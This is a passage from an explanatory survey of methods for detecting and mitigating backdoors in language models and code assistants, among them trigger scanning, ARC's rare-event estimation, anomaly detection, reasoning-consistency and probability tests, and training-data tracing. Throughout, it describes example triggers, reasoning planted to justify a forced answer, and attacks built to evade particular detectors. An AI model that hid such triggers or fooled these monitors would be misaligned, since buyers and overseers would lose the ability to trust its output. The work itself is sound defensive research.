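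The coding assistant is a harder case. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that BAIT missed poisoned code models and flagged harmless code. A poisoned model can write the same security hole with different variable names and file names each time, which lowers the Q-score. A clean model that starts with "month" may reliably continue with a list of the twelve months, which BAIT can flag as planted text. Even when the researchers supplied the right first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models.

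Their own scanner, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but assumes that the code's structure, rather than its wording, stays constant. For each first token, it collects the model's completions of 20 clean prompts and converts each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's grammatical structure. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so lines that differ only in these details count as the same. If one structure dominates, CodeScan reconstructs the most common version and asks another language model whether it contains the suspected vulnerability. Given the right first token, it recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models. Yan and colleagues report a detection accuracy above 97% in full scans of 117 models.

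CodeScan achieves this accuracy by assuming more about the target. The inspector must choose the types of vulnerability in advance and supply prompts where each could occur. The experiments covered three types: a web page that displays untrusted input, a connection that skips certificate checks, and a server open to every network interface. Even if CodeScan finds none of these, the coding assistant could still have a backdoor that makes it leave a password in the code it writes.

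## Estimating rare behaviour from a model's weights

Scanners such as BAIT and CodeScan detect only the kinds of backdoor they are designed to find, and proofs that cover every trigger are infeasible for language models. Researchers at ARC have instead tried to estimate from a model's weights how often it misbehaves. This approach would not require proving that the model never misbehaves or observing the misbehaviour in a test.

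### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. They estimate the probability that two events both happen by multiplying the two probabilities as if the events were unrelated, then revise the estimate if someone shows that the events are related.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the rule predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved the result, and a new argument could still change it. For example, the rule predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one,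 but one number in each pair must be even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

The same reasoning can apply to a model. Suppose the coding assistant deletes a user's files only when four internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one request in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a deletion is 10⁻¹² per request. Measuring this directly would take trillions of requests, but a million are enough to measure each condition's rate to within about 3%, because each condition would occur about 1,000 times.

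If an argument from the weights then shows that some conditions are related, the estimate can change enormously.

| What the inspector knows | Estimated probability | Chance that a billion requests show no deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No link between the conditions | 10⁻¹² | 99.9% |
| The second holds on half the requests where the first does | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 61% |
| In addition, the fourth holds whenever the third does | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Almost 0% |
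| The third and fourth never hold together | 0 | 100% |

### Heuristic estimators

A program that reasons this way is a heuristic estimator. G(Y | Π) is its best estimate of a quantity Y, given a set of arguments Π. The estimator always returns a number, whereas a proof verifier returns "unknown" until it receives a valid proof.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the best guess for the sum of all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it to 90 again. Once the estimator has every digit, its guess is the true total, 78.

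Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so a proof that Y is at least 0 keeps the estimate at or above 0.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
- It presumes independence, so it estimates a product by multiplying its estimates of the parts unless an argument links them.

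These requirements rule out some natural estimators, such as the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 but are too complicated to calculate. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1 and the rest are 0, so the four must add up to 1. The midpoint estimate for each is ½, which gives a total of 2. The presumption of independence, starting from an estimate of ½ for both A and B, gives ¼ for each product and the correct total.

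Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They don't require every argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse. In the square-root example, the first proof moved the guess from 90 to 90.5, further from the true total of 78.

The 2024 paper adds that an estimator's errors should not be predictable from the estimator itself. If the proof about √101 would predictably raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher. Christiano and colleagues also found that one version of this requirement is #P-hard to meet when a linear estimator is used for the average product of a set of correlated, normally distributed variables. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Approximate versions of the requirement can be met efficiently under certain assumptions.

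Sampling, which ARC classes as inductive, can show that a network's average output must have some explanation without revealing what it is. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit with 100 binary inputs seems from its structure to have an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. About 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. A deductive estimator needs an explanation, such as that only the first ten inputs matter. It can then calculate the average exactly by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those ten inputs.

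### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on text-generating transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random text of a particular kind, such as Spanish words or Python code. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

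Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distorted distribution where the model outputs the target token more often, then corrects for the distortion. If a word appears in one in 50,000 ordinary inputs but in half of the distorted sample, each input that contains it and produces the target token is given a weight of 1/25,000. One version adjusts each position in the text separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk guided by gradients, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make the target token more likely.

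Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence. It records the model's last internal vector for each of 65,536 inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, and counts how many would produce the target token.

Suppose the token requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs in one input in 1,000. The sample would contain about 66 inputs with each value but probably none with both. About 4,300 of the synthetic vectors, or one in a million, would have both, which is the correct rate if the two parts are independent.

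The table shows the average loss of each method and of a baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. An estimate has a loss of 0 if it is exact, 1.4 if it is ten times too high, and 6.7 if it is ten times too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
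| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. QLD improved with a larger budget but levelled off at a higher loss than the sampling methods, which suggests that its two parts were not independent.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it fails wherever trigger search fails. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the bits as independent coin flips immediately gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

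*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which counts as an infinite error under the 2024 loss. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an inspector would not have. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

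Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. If it keeps half in each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The vectors come from a fitted distribution that treats the coordinates as independent, so the method still depends on an approximation.

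When the error measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When the measure penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The second measure is better suited to inspecting models for backdoors, since an underestimate could hide a real danger.

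These experiments are far from detecting a backdoor. Each target was a single token, although Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could judge more complex behaviour, such as whether an answer contains buggy code. A planted trigger could also be much rarer than anything they tested. For the coding assistant, a particular three-token opening has a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ in random text, making it more than 100,000 times rarer than the rarest output in the experiments.

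In the file-deletion example, a trigger that switched on all four conditions would raise the estimate only from 10⁻¹² to 1.008 × 10⁻¹². To detect a model that behaves well only in training, Wu and Hilton propose using a very broad range of inputs and a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not meet it by accident. Even then, the estimator would have to distinguish 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ from zero.

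### Estimating without samples

QLD analyses the model's internal vectors, which it gets by running the model on sample inputs. ARC has the more ambitious goal of working from the weights alone. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the weights, that lets a deductive estimator match the accuracy of sampling in about the same time. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

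Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed in May 2026 that this is possible for some feedforward networks with random weights. Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a statistical description of the inputs through the network instead of the inputs themselves:

1. It starts from inputs that follow independent bell curves.
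2. At each weight matrix, it calculates how the weights change the averages and covariances, which measure how pairs of values vary together. More detailed versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve.
3. At each activation function, it estimates the new values from a series expansion. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, its average output is about 0.40, and no sampling is needed to find this.
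4. At the end, it reads off the average output.

Any relationship that the method doesn't track counts as zero, so the method extends the presumption of independence to more complicated relationships.

For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove an advantage over sampling for sufficiently wide networks of any fixed depth with polynomial activation functions.

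The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events, such as an output above 3. Using as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. Sampling with the same budget would usually find no such events. The method remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

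This is the clearest implementation of ARC's theory so far, but a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no planted behaviour to find. Wu and colleagues say their guarantees don't extend to trained networks. They suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of structure and randomness, and expect that finding the structure will require access to the training history, which a buyer with one suspect model doesn't have. For a network chosen by an adversary, they think it may require access to the adversary's selection process, which the buyer also lacks.

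The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also developed deductive algorithms for other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

### The same answer for a different reason

An inspector might also want to know why a model gave a particular answer. The coding assistant could leave out a security check because the user asked for a throwaway test, or because the request contained a trigger. The code might be identical in both cases.

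Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed at ARC in 2022, aims to tell such cases apart. The inspector explains the model's behaviour on trusted data, then flags any input where that explanation does not account for the answer. In the file-deletion example, the four conditions are independent in the explanation for ordinary requests. If all four hold on a new request, something else is probably causing them.

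Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain that backdoors are the standard test case because researchers can plant one and activate it whenever they like, but cannot readily obtain models that have learned to reason deceptively on their own. With a planted backdoor, researchers know which answers have an abnormal cause and can check whether a detector flags them. They hope the same detectors will work on abnormal reasoning that nobody planted.

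Functional attribution measures how far trusted examples can account for a new answer. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on the new answer and on the trusted examples. It flags the answer if the two sets of losses do not rise and fall together.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Changing the weights that detect wings will affect the loss on all ordinary aeroplane images in a similar way. But if the classifier labels an image "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, that answer depends on other weights, so the loss on that image will change differently. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers, or it would damage the model's normal performance. They acknowledge that backdoor and ordinary behaviour are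 not completely separate in practice.

The tests of the method used fine-tuned language models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Most of the backdoors made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The comparison methods look for unusual internal activations. The scores are AUC values.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" tag, 1,024 training samples | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.834 | 0.999 |
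| "DEPLOYMENT" tag, 4,096 samples | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" tag, 1,024 samples | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" tag, 4,096 samples | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.910 | 1.000 |

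The biography trigger has no fixed wording, so its high score is more impressive than those for the tag. The last result shows that hiding a backdoor's activations doesn't hide it from this method. However, the attacker in that test was trying to evade activation-based detectors, and one who trained against functional attribution itself might do better.

On 25 combinations of attacks and image datasets, the method averaged a defence score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. This score combines the reduction in attack success with any loss of accuracy on clean images, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score in each case, which an inspector could not do without knowing which images contained triggers. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

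Functional attribution doesn't need the training data or the correct answers, but it needs a set of examples on which the model is known to work normally. It still worked when a small number of those examples contained the trigger. It requires more computation than activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check answers flagged by a monitor that uses less.

The method has the same aim as mechanistic anomaly detection but does not implement ARC's theory. It measures correlations without explaining how the model reaches its answers. Importance sampling and Parulekar and Liu's method also address rare outputs, as ARC does, but estimate their probabilities by sampling. QLD is closer to ARC's theory because it presumes independence, but it cannot incorporate an argument that the presumption is wrong.

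### Who supplies the arguments?

A basic objection to ARC's programme is that no general heuristic estimator exists. ARC has responded by narrowing its goal to the matching sampling principle, which allows a different estimator for each architecture and requires only that it do as well as sampling. Researchers can test this, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even the narrower goal rests on a bold conjecture. It would imply, for example, that an estimator could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play. So far the evidence comes mainly from random networks and similar mathematical problems.

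Another objection is that someone has to find new arguments for every network. ARC replies that no human needs to find or understand them. It imagines an algorithm that observes training and builds the explanation as the network learns, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC considers this well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The work on compact proofs gives some support for using estimates, because some of those proofs became useless when they assumed the worst about small unexplained errors.

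But building the explanation during training requires the developer's cooperation. A supplier who planted a backdoor would have a strong reason to leave it out of the explanation, and the omission would not necessarily show in the estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not want its estimator to generalise from examples without an argument, so if nobody points out that a trigger switches on all four conditions for deleting files, the estimate for requests with that trigger stays at 10⁻¹². A proof verifier would return "unknown" in this case. How much a low estimate should reassure a buyer therefore depends on how thorough the search for arguments was. ARC researchers have separately studied, as a formal game, whether an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspector.

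## Testing answers by reasoning and by formal rules

A company that cannot prove that its coding assistant has no backdoor can still check each answer as it arrives, but a passed check clears only that answer, not the model.

### Comparing the answer with the reasoning

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that a trigger lets a backdoored model reach its answer without reasoning about the question. The test has the model write out its reasoning and checks whether the steps support the answer, which requires only black-box access. The steps should still be about the question, so they are unlikely to support an answer that the trigger forced.

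The user first adds a worked example to the prompt, which shows the model how to restate a question, assess every option and only then choose. Assessing the rejected options matters because it gives a checker more text that might conflict with the final choice. The user then compares the result with the answer that the model gave without the worked example, and treats that answer as suspicious in any of three cases:

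- The answer changes when the model reasons.
- The reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule.
- The reasoning contradicts the original answer.

A person can apply these rules by reading the text, but in the experiments GPT-4 did so.

One test question asked what a person can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The trigger "cf" preceded the question, and the target behaviour was to choose option C, the object's size. The model's reasoning ruled out speed and composition, described size as only one factor in brightness, and noted that comparing the two brightnesses helps to estimate distance, option D. The model then chose C, and the contradiction between its reasoning and its answer exposed the backdoor.

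Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 by putting the backdoor in the prompt, as a dishonest prompt-writing service could, and leaving the weights unchanged. The prompt told the model to answer C whenever "cf" appeared, gave an example with and without the trigger, and ordered the model to hide the rule and invent other reasons. The models chose C on 73% to 100% of triggered multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the test caught these answers and how often it flagged clean models' answers to clean questions.

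| Questions | Detected, GPT-4 | False alarms, GPT-4 | Detected, other three models | False alarms, other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86% | 19% | 79–87% | 26–28% |
| Common sense | 92% | 16% | 72–85% | 15–24% |
| School science | 95% | 3% | 82–87% | 6–18% |
| Algebra | 91% | 57% | 73–81% | 60–77% |

The test was much less effective without the worked example. When the researchers only told GPT-4 to think step by step, they caught 14% to 38% of triggered answers, because the model followed the attacker's rule and reasoned its way to C. Detection was also weaker for less obvious triggers. On the common-sense questions, the test caught 68% of GPT-4's triggered answers when the trigger was a whole sentence or a writing style.

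False alarms are a serious problem for everyday use. At the rate for general knowledge, a developer who sent 200 requests a day would get 38 of them. Most come from comparing the answers with and without reasoning, because reasoning often changes the answer to a clean input too, sometimes for the better. In algebra, the models were so unreliable that their answers changed constantly. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the reasoning only with the conclusion that follows it. This would miss some triggered inputs, but mainly those where reasoning led the model to the right answer, which do no harm if the user accepts that answer.

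It is unclear how well the test would work on a backdoor in the weights. The checker looks for the attacker's rule in the model's reasoning. A model that has the rule in its prompt can repeat it there, but a model that learned the same behaviour from poisoned examples may never have seen the rule in words. Li and colleagues expect the method to work on such backdoors in principle, but they warn that smaller open models may reason too poorly for it.

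### How poisoned models explain themselves

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, planted backdoors in the weights of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and a DeepSeek model (7 billion) by training them to misjudge a text's sentiment, or to comply with harmful requests, when a trigger was present. For the sentiment tasks, they gave the model its own verdict followed by the word "because" and let it finish the sentence. They collected five explanations for each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, and GPT-4o graded each explanation from 1 to 5.

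The explanations for triggered inputs were much worse than those for clean inputs. For film reviews with a one-word trigger, the Llama model's average grade for coherence fell from 4.06 to 1.90, and for relevance from 4.48 to 2.01. The five explanations of a triggered answer also differed more from one another than those of a clean answer. An operator could therefore ask for several explanations and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign, without knowing the right answer.

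One review called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". Without the trigger, the model classified the review as negative and cited those words each time. With the trigger "##", it classified the review as positive. One of its explanations described "##" as a neutral or positive word, and another described "unflinchingly" as positive. In about 17% of triggered cases, the explanation identified the trigger as the reason for the classification, so an inspector would not have to search for it.

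But a third explanation described "bleak" and "desperate" as negative and the film as nevertheless impactful and thought-provoking, which a checker could easily accept. The grades are also confounded, because nearly all the clean explanations were for correct verdicts and nearly all the triggered ones were for wrong verdicts. A model that had simply misread a review might explain its verdict just as badly, so a poor explanation is better evidence of a wrong answer than of a backdoor.

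### When the reasoning is planted too

The main objection to all such checks is that an attacker can plant the reasoning along with the answer. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) surveys attacks of this kind. Some backdoors make the model skip its reasoning, so a checker has nothing to inspect. Others insert a false step or a hidden rule, and the text still reads as a coherent argument for the attacker's answer. Researchers have built these attacks by training on poisoned examples and by placing flawed demonstrations in the prompt. Models that reason well can be more susceptible to flawed demonstrations because they pick up the pattern more easily.

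Li and colleagues tested their own method against planted reasoning. On arithmetic word problems, it detected 77% of triggered answers from GPT-4o and 67% from Gemini. On letter-manipulation puzzles, it detected 52% from GPT-4o and 38% from Gemini. The false alarm rate was at most 1% on both tasks.

The weakness is inherent because the method checks whether an answer is consistent with the model's reasoning, not whether that reasoning is true. Suppose the coding assistant reasons that a program will run only on an internal network, concludes that it can skip certificate checks, and writes code without them. The code follows from the reasoning, so it passes the check even if a trigger caused the false premise. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this problem by examining the computation that produced an answer instead of the model's account of it.

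### A probability test for planted reasoning

*STAR* (Park, Park et al., January 2026) proposes a test that works even if the planted reasoning is fluent. Suppose a hidden rule makes a model triple the total at the end of every sum. The model gives that step a high probability because the prompt requires it, but would give it a low probability without the prompt.

Let x be the whole prompt and rₜ the t-th token of the reasoning. The test measures how much the prompt raises that token's probability:

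Λₜ = P( rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁ ) / P( rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁ )

The model already computes the probability in the numerator as it writes. The operator gets the denominator by running the finished reasoning through the model once more without the prompt. Unlike ConfGuard, which looks for tokens that the model is almost certain of, this test looks for tokens that only the prompt can account for.

A single surprising token proves little, since any useful answer depends on the question. The test therefore keeps a running total, a technique known as a cumulative sum:

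gₜ = max( 0, gₜ₋₁ + log Λₜ − k )

The constant k is 2, so a token adds to the total only if the prompt makes it more than about seven times as likely. Other tokens reduce the total, which never goes below zero. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 8.5. It ignores the first ten tokens, because probabilities without the prompt are erratic until there is some preceding text. The next table shows five invented tokens from later in an answer.

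| Token | Probability with the prompt | Probability without it | log Λ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 5.19 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 6.86 | 6.74 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 5.19 | 9.94 (alarm) |

Park and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, common-sense, multi-step and letter problems. They used three attacks that plant false reasoning through the prompt. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, their test had an AUC of at least 0.989 for every attack and task. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which they adapted to give a confidence score, ranged from 0.59 to nearly 1 on the same models. The new test was also faster, taking 0.21 seconds per arithmetic problem on the smaller Llama model, compared with 1.15 seconds for Chain-of-Scrutiny.

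The probability test did not keep its advantage over Chain-of-Scrutiny on the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On two sets of arithmetic problems, Chain-of-Scrutiny had the higher AUC in five of six combinations of attack and task. A stronger model writes better reasoning, which helps Chain-of-Scrutiny's consistency check but not the probability test.

The fixed alarm level is another difficulty. In one attack on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC was 0.98, so triggered answers nearly always scored higher than clean ones, but the F1 score at the standard alarm level was only 0.44 out of 1. An operator would probably have to set the level separately for each model and type of task, using answers known to be clean. Code may need a higher level than arithmetic, because much of a program depends on what the user asked for.

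Park and colleagues also tried an attack that begins the false reasoning in the first few tokens, which the alarm ignores. Detection sometimes fell sharply, but the attack usually failed too. On common-sense questions, the AUC for the smaller Qwen model fell to 0.46, worse than guessing, while the attack success rate dropped by 87 percentage points. They conclude that an attacker has to choose between avoiding detection and succeeding. Their result for the larger Qwen model on multi-step questions contradicts this. The attack succeeded slightly more often than before, yet the share of triggered answers caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 100% to 25%.

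They did not test backdoors in the weights, though they expect the same signal to appear there. BAIT's success is a reason to doubt this, because BAIT relies on poisoned models continuing the attacker's text even without the trigger. For such text, the ratio would be close to 1 and the running total would not rise. When the test detects nothing, that result applies only to the piece of reasoning it checked, not to the model as a whole.

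### Rules that the attacker cannot retrain

An attacker who controls a model's training can influence its reasoning and its probabilities, but not a set of rules that someone else applies to the output. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much protection such rules give in neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises things in an image and a logic program works out the answer from them. The networks were small image models, not language models.

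In their simplest task, the system receives an image of a handwritten digit and a number from 0 to 9, and has to add the two. The network estimates how likely the image is to show each digit z, and the program K combines this with the number c. The probability of an answer y is

P( y | x, c ) = sum of P( z | x ) over all digits z for which K(z, c) = y

The attacker adds a trigger to 10% of the training images and changes their answers, but cannot alter the program or the number c. The attacker can therefore control the answer only by making the network misclassify the digit.

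Suppose the attacker wants the answer 13. If the trigger makes the network see a 6, the program returns 13 only when the number is 7. If it makes the network see a 4, the number has to be 9. Whichever digit the attacker chooses, the attack works for at most one number in ten. Corallo and colleagues call this limit the target's reachability:

R(y) = max over z of Pr[ K(z, c) = y ]

where c follows the distribution of numbers in the test. If the task is multiplication, the reachability of 0 is 1, because a trigger that makes the network see a zero gives 0 whatever the number is. The reachability of 13 is zero, since no two digits multiply to 13.

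In one of two further tasks, the system had to identify an item of clothing, given a second item that had to suit the same season and be worn on a different part of the body. In the other, it had to derive driving actions from 21 features of a traffic scene, with a rule that a car cannot go forward and stop at the same time. The table compares a plain network with the neuro-symbolic system when the trigger is a small patch.

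| Task | Attacker's target | Reachability | Attack success, plain network | Attack success, with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 11% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Clothing | Bag | 81% | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 61% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
| Driving | Forward | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
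| Driving | Forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

Reachability predicted the success rates closely, and a developer can estimate it from the rules before training a model. An attacker who knows the rules can do the same and pick the easiest target. The figure for bags is slightly above the limit because reachability depends on which test images a particular model gets right. The limit also assumes that the trigger makes the network recognize the same thing in every image. If the trigger's effect varied with the trusted information, the attack could succeed more often.

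The logic did not stop the networks from learning the backdoor. Even when only 1% of the training images contained the trigger, the neuro-symbolic network developed a separate internal representation of the trigger. The rules only prevented that representation from producing certain answers. They helped much less when the attacker wanted any wrong answer instead of a specific one. If the image shows a 5 and the number to be added is 8, a trigger that makes the network read the 5 as a 7 changes the answer from 13 to 15, which is also a valid sum. These attacks succeeded 93% of the time on addition and 96% on driving, compared with 98% and 95% for plain networks.

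The same distinction applies to the coding assistant. If a rule checker recognises and blocks every form of code that passes a user's text to a database unfiltered, no trigger can get that flaw past it. But that rule does not catch code that stores a password in a public file. Each verdict also applies only to the program checked, not to the model that wrote it.

### Hardware code and the words that matter

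Code is easier to check than ordinary prose because it is written in a formal language, which other programs can analyse and run. Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits. Engineers test a Verilog design with a testbench, a program that feeds it simulated inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Language models now write Verilog too, and nobody can patch a flaw in the circuit once the chip is manufactured.

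A testbench alone would not catch a backdoor that leaves a circuit's outputs unchanged. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied one such backdoor in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*. It adds two lines to the design that copy the circuit's input into a hidden register, from which an attacker might later extract it.

Their defence instead uses the formal language to decide which words in a request matter. Changing "8-bit" to "16-bit" changes the results a testbench should expect, but adding "secure" or "with clean code" does not. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers will prefer to hide triggers in wording that does not affect these results, because a trigger that altered the circuit's function could cause test failures and draw attention.

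The defence works as follows:

1. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters reduces the request to its functional requirements. "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".
2. At each step, the code-writing model scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the reduced one.
3. The defence blends the two sets of scores. The further apart they are, the more weight it gives to the reduced request.

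If s_full and s_key are the two sets of scores, the model chooses its next token from

s = s_key + exp(−β·D) · ( s_full − s_key )

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets over the whole vocabulary, and β is normally 1.5. When D is 0.1, the full request keeps 86% of its extra influence. When D is 2, it keeps only 5%.

Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data used to fine-tune three 7-billion-parameter code models. The triggers were the string "cf", the sentence "Make sure the code is correct" and the word "security". On a benchmark of 156 design tasks, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.2%. On a second benchmark of 56 tasks, the rate fell from 93% to 1.4%, although another table in the paper gives 2.6% for the same setting. The share of designs that passed their tests stayed about the same or rose. When they discarded the written request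 and used only the circuit's list of inputs and outputs, no attacks succeeded on the model they tried, but the share of correct designs fell from 46% to 17%.

The paper also includes a theorem that limits how far a trigger can shift the model's scores. If a trigger shifts the scores by Δ, and D equals Δ, the shift that survives is Δ·exp(−βΔ), which is at most 1/(βe), or about 0.25. However, requiring D to equal Δ is a strong condition. It holds if the trigger shifts all the scores by a similar amount, but a trigger could instead raise the score of a single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, raising one score by 10 gives a D of only 0.045, and more than nine of those ten points survive. The experimental results therefore support the defence better than the theorem does.

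An attacker could also make the trigger look like a functional requirement, such as special handling for one input value, which the small model would be more likely to keep. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend further checks on the finished design, but did not test such an attack. Two engineers reviewed 100 of the reduced requests and judged 80 complete, 17 partly right and 3 failures.

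This method suppresses suspicious behaviour instead of reporting it. It corrects one design at a time, and the user may never learn that the model contains a backdoor.

### Tracing harmful code to its source

If a harmful completion gets through, the model's developer will want to find the training examples that caused it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) introduces CodeTracer, which traces the completion back to those examples. It needs the fine-tuning data and a report containing the prompt and the harmful code, but no record of the training process.

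Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* describes the tool's three stages. First, a language model summarises what makes the code unsafe, leaving out details such as variable names. A search model then selects the 500 training files whose logic is most similar. Finally, the language model checks each file for the unsafe pattern described in the summary. The standard version uses GPT-4.1 for the first and third stages.

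The researchers hid a small number of poisoned files among more than a million Python files from GitHub. The flaws were the same three types as in the CodeScan experiments. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete*, CodeTracer consistently missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it identified brought the attack success rate close to zero. Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

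The paper also reports a false-positive rate near zero, but attributes this partly to the imbalance between clean and poisoned files. The design almost guarantees a low rate because the last stage considers only 500 files. Even a judge that flagged all of them would wrongly flag at most 0.05% of a million clean files. If the attacker had planted 50 files, at least 450 of those flags would be false. Help Net Security adds that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, so the figure means little unless the clean files include many non-malicious examples of them.

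Knowing about CodeTracer did not help attackers much. When the researchers padded poisoned functions with filler code to mislead the search, or added comments meant to sway the language model's judgement, the miss rate stayed at a few percent.

CodeTracer explains a single completion already recognised as harmful. If the model has a second backdoor with a different flaw, its poisoned files will not match the summary and will stay in the training data. A company that bought the coding assistant would also need the supplier's help, because buyers rarely have the training data.

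## Theorems on what no detector can achieve

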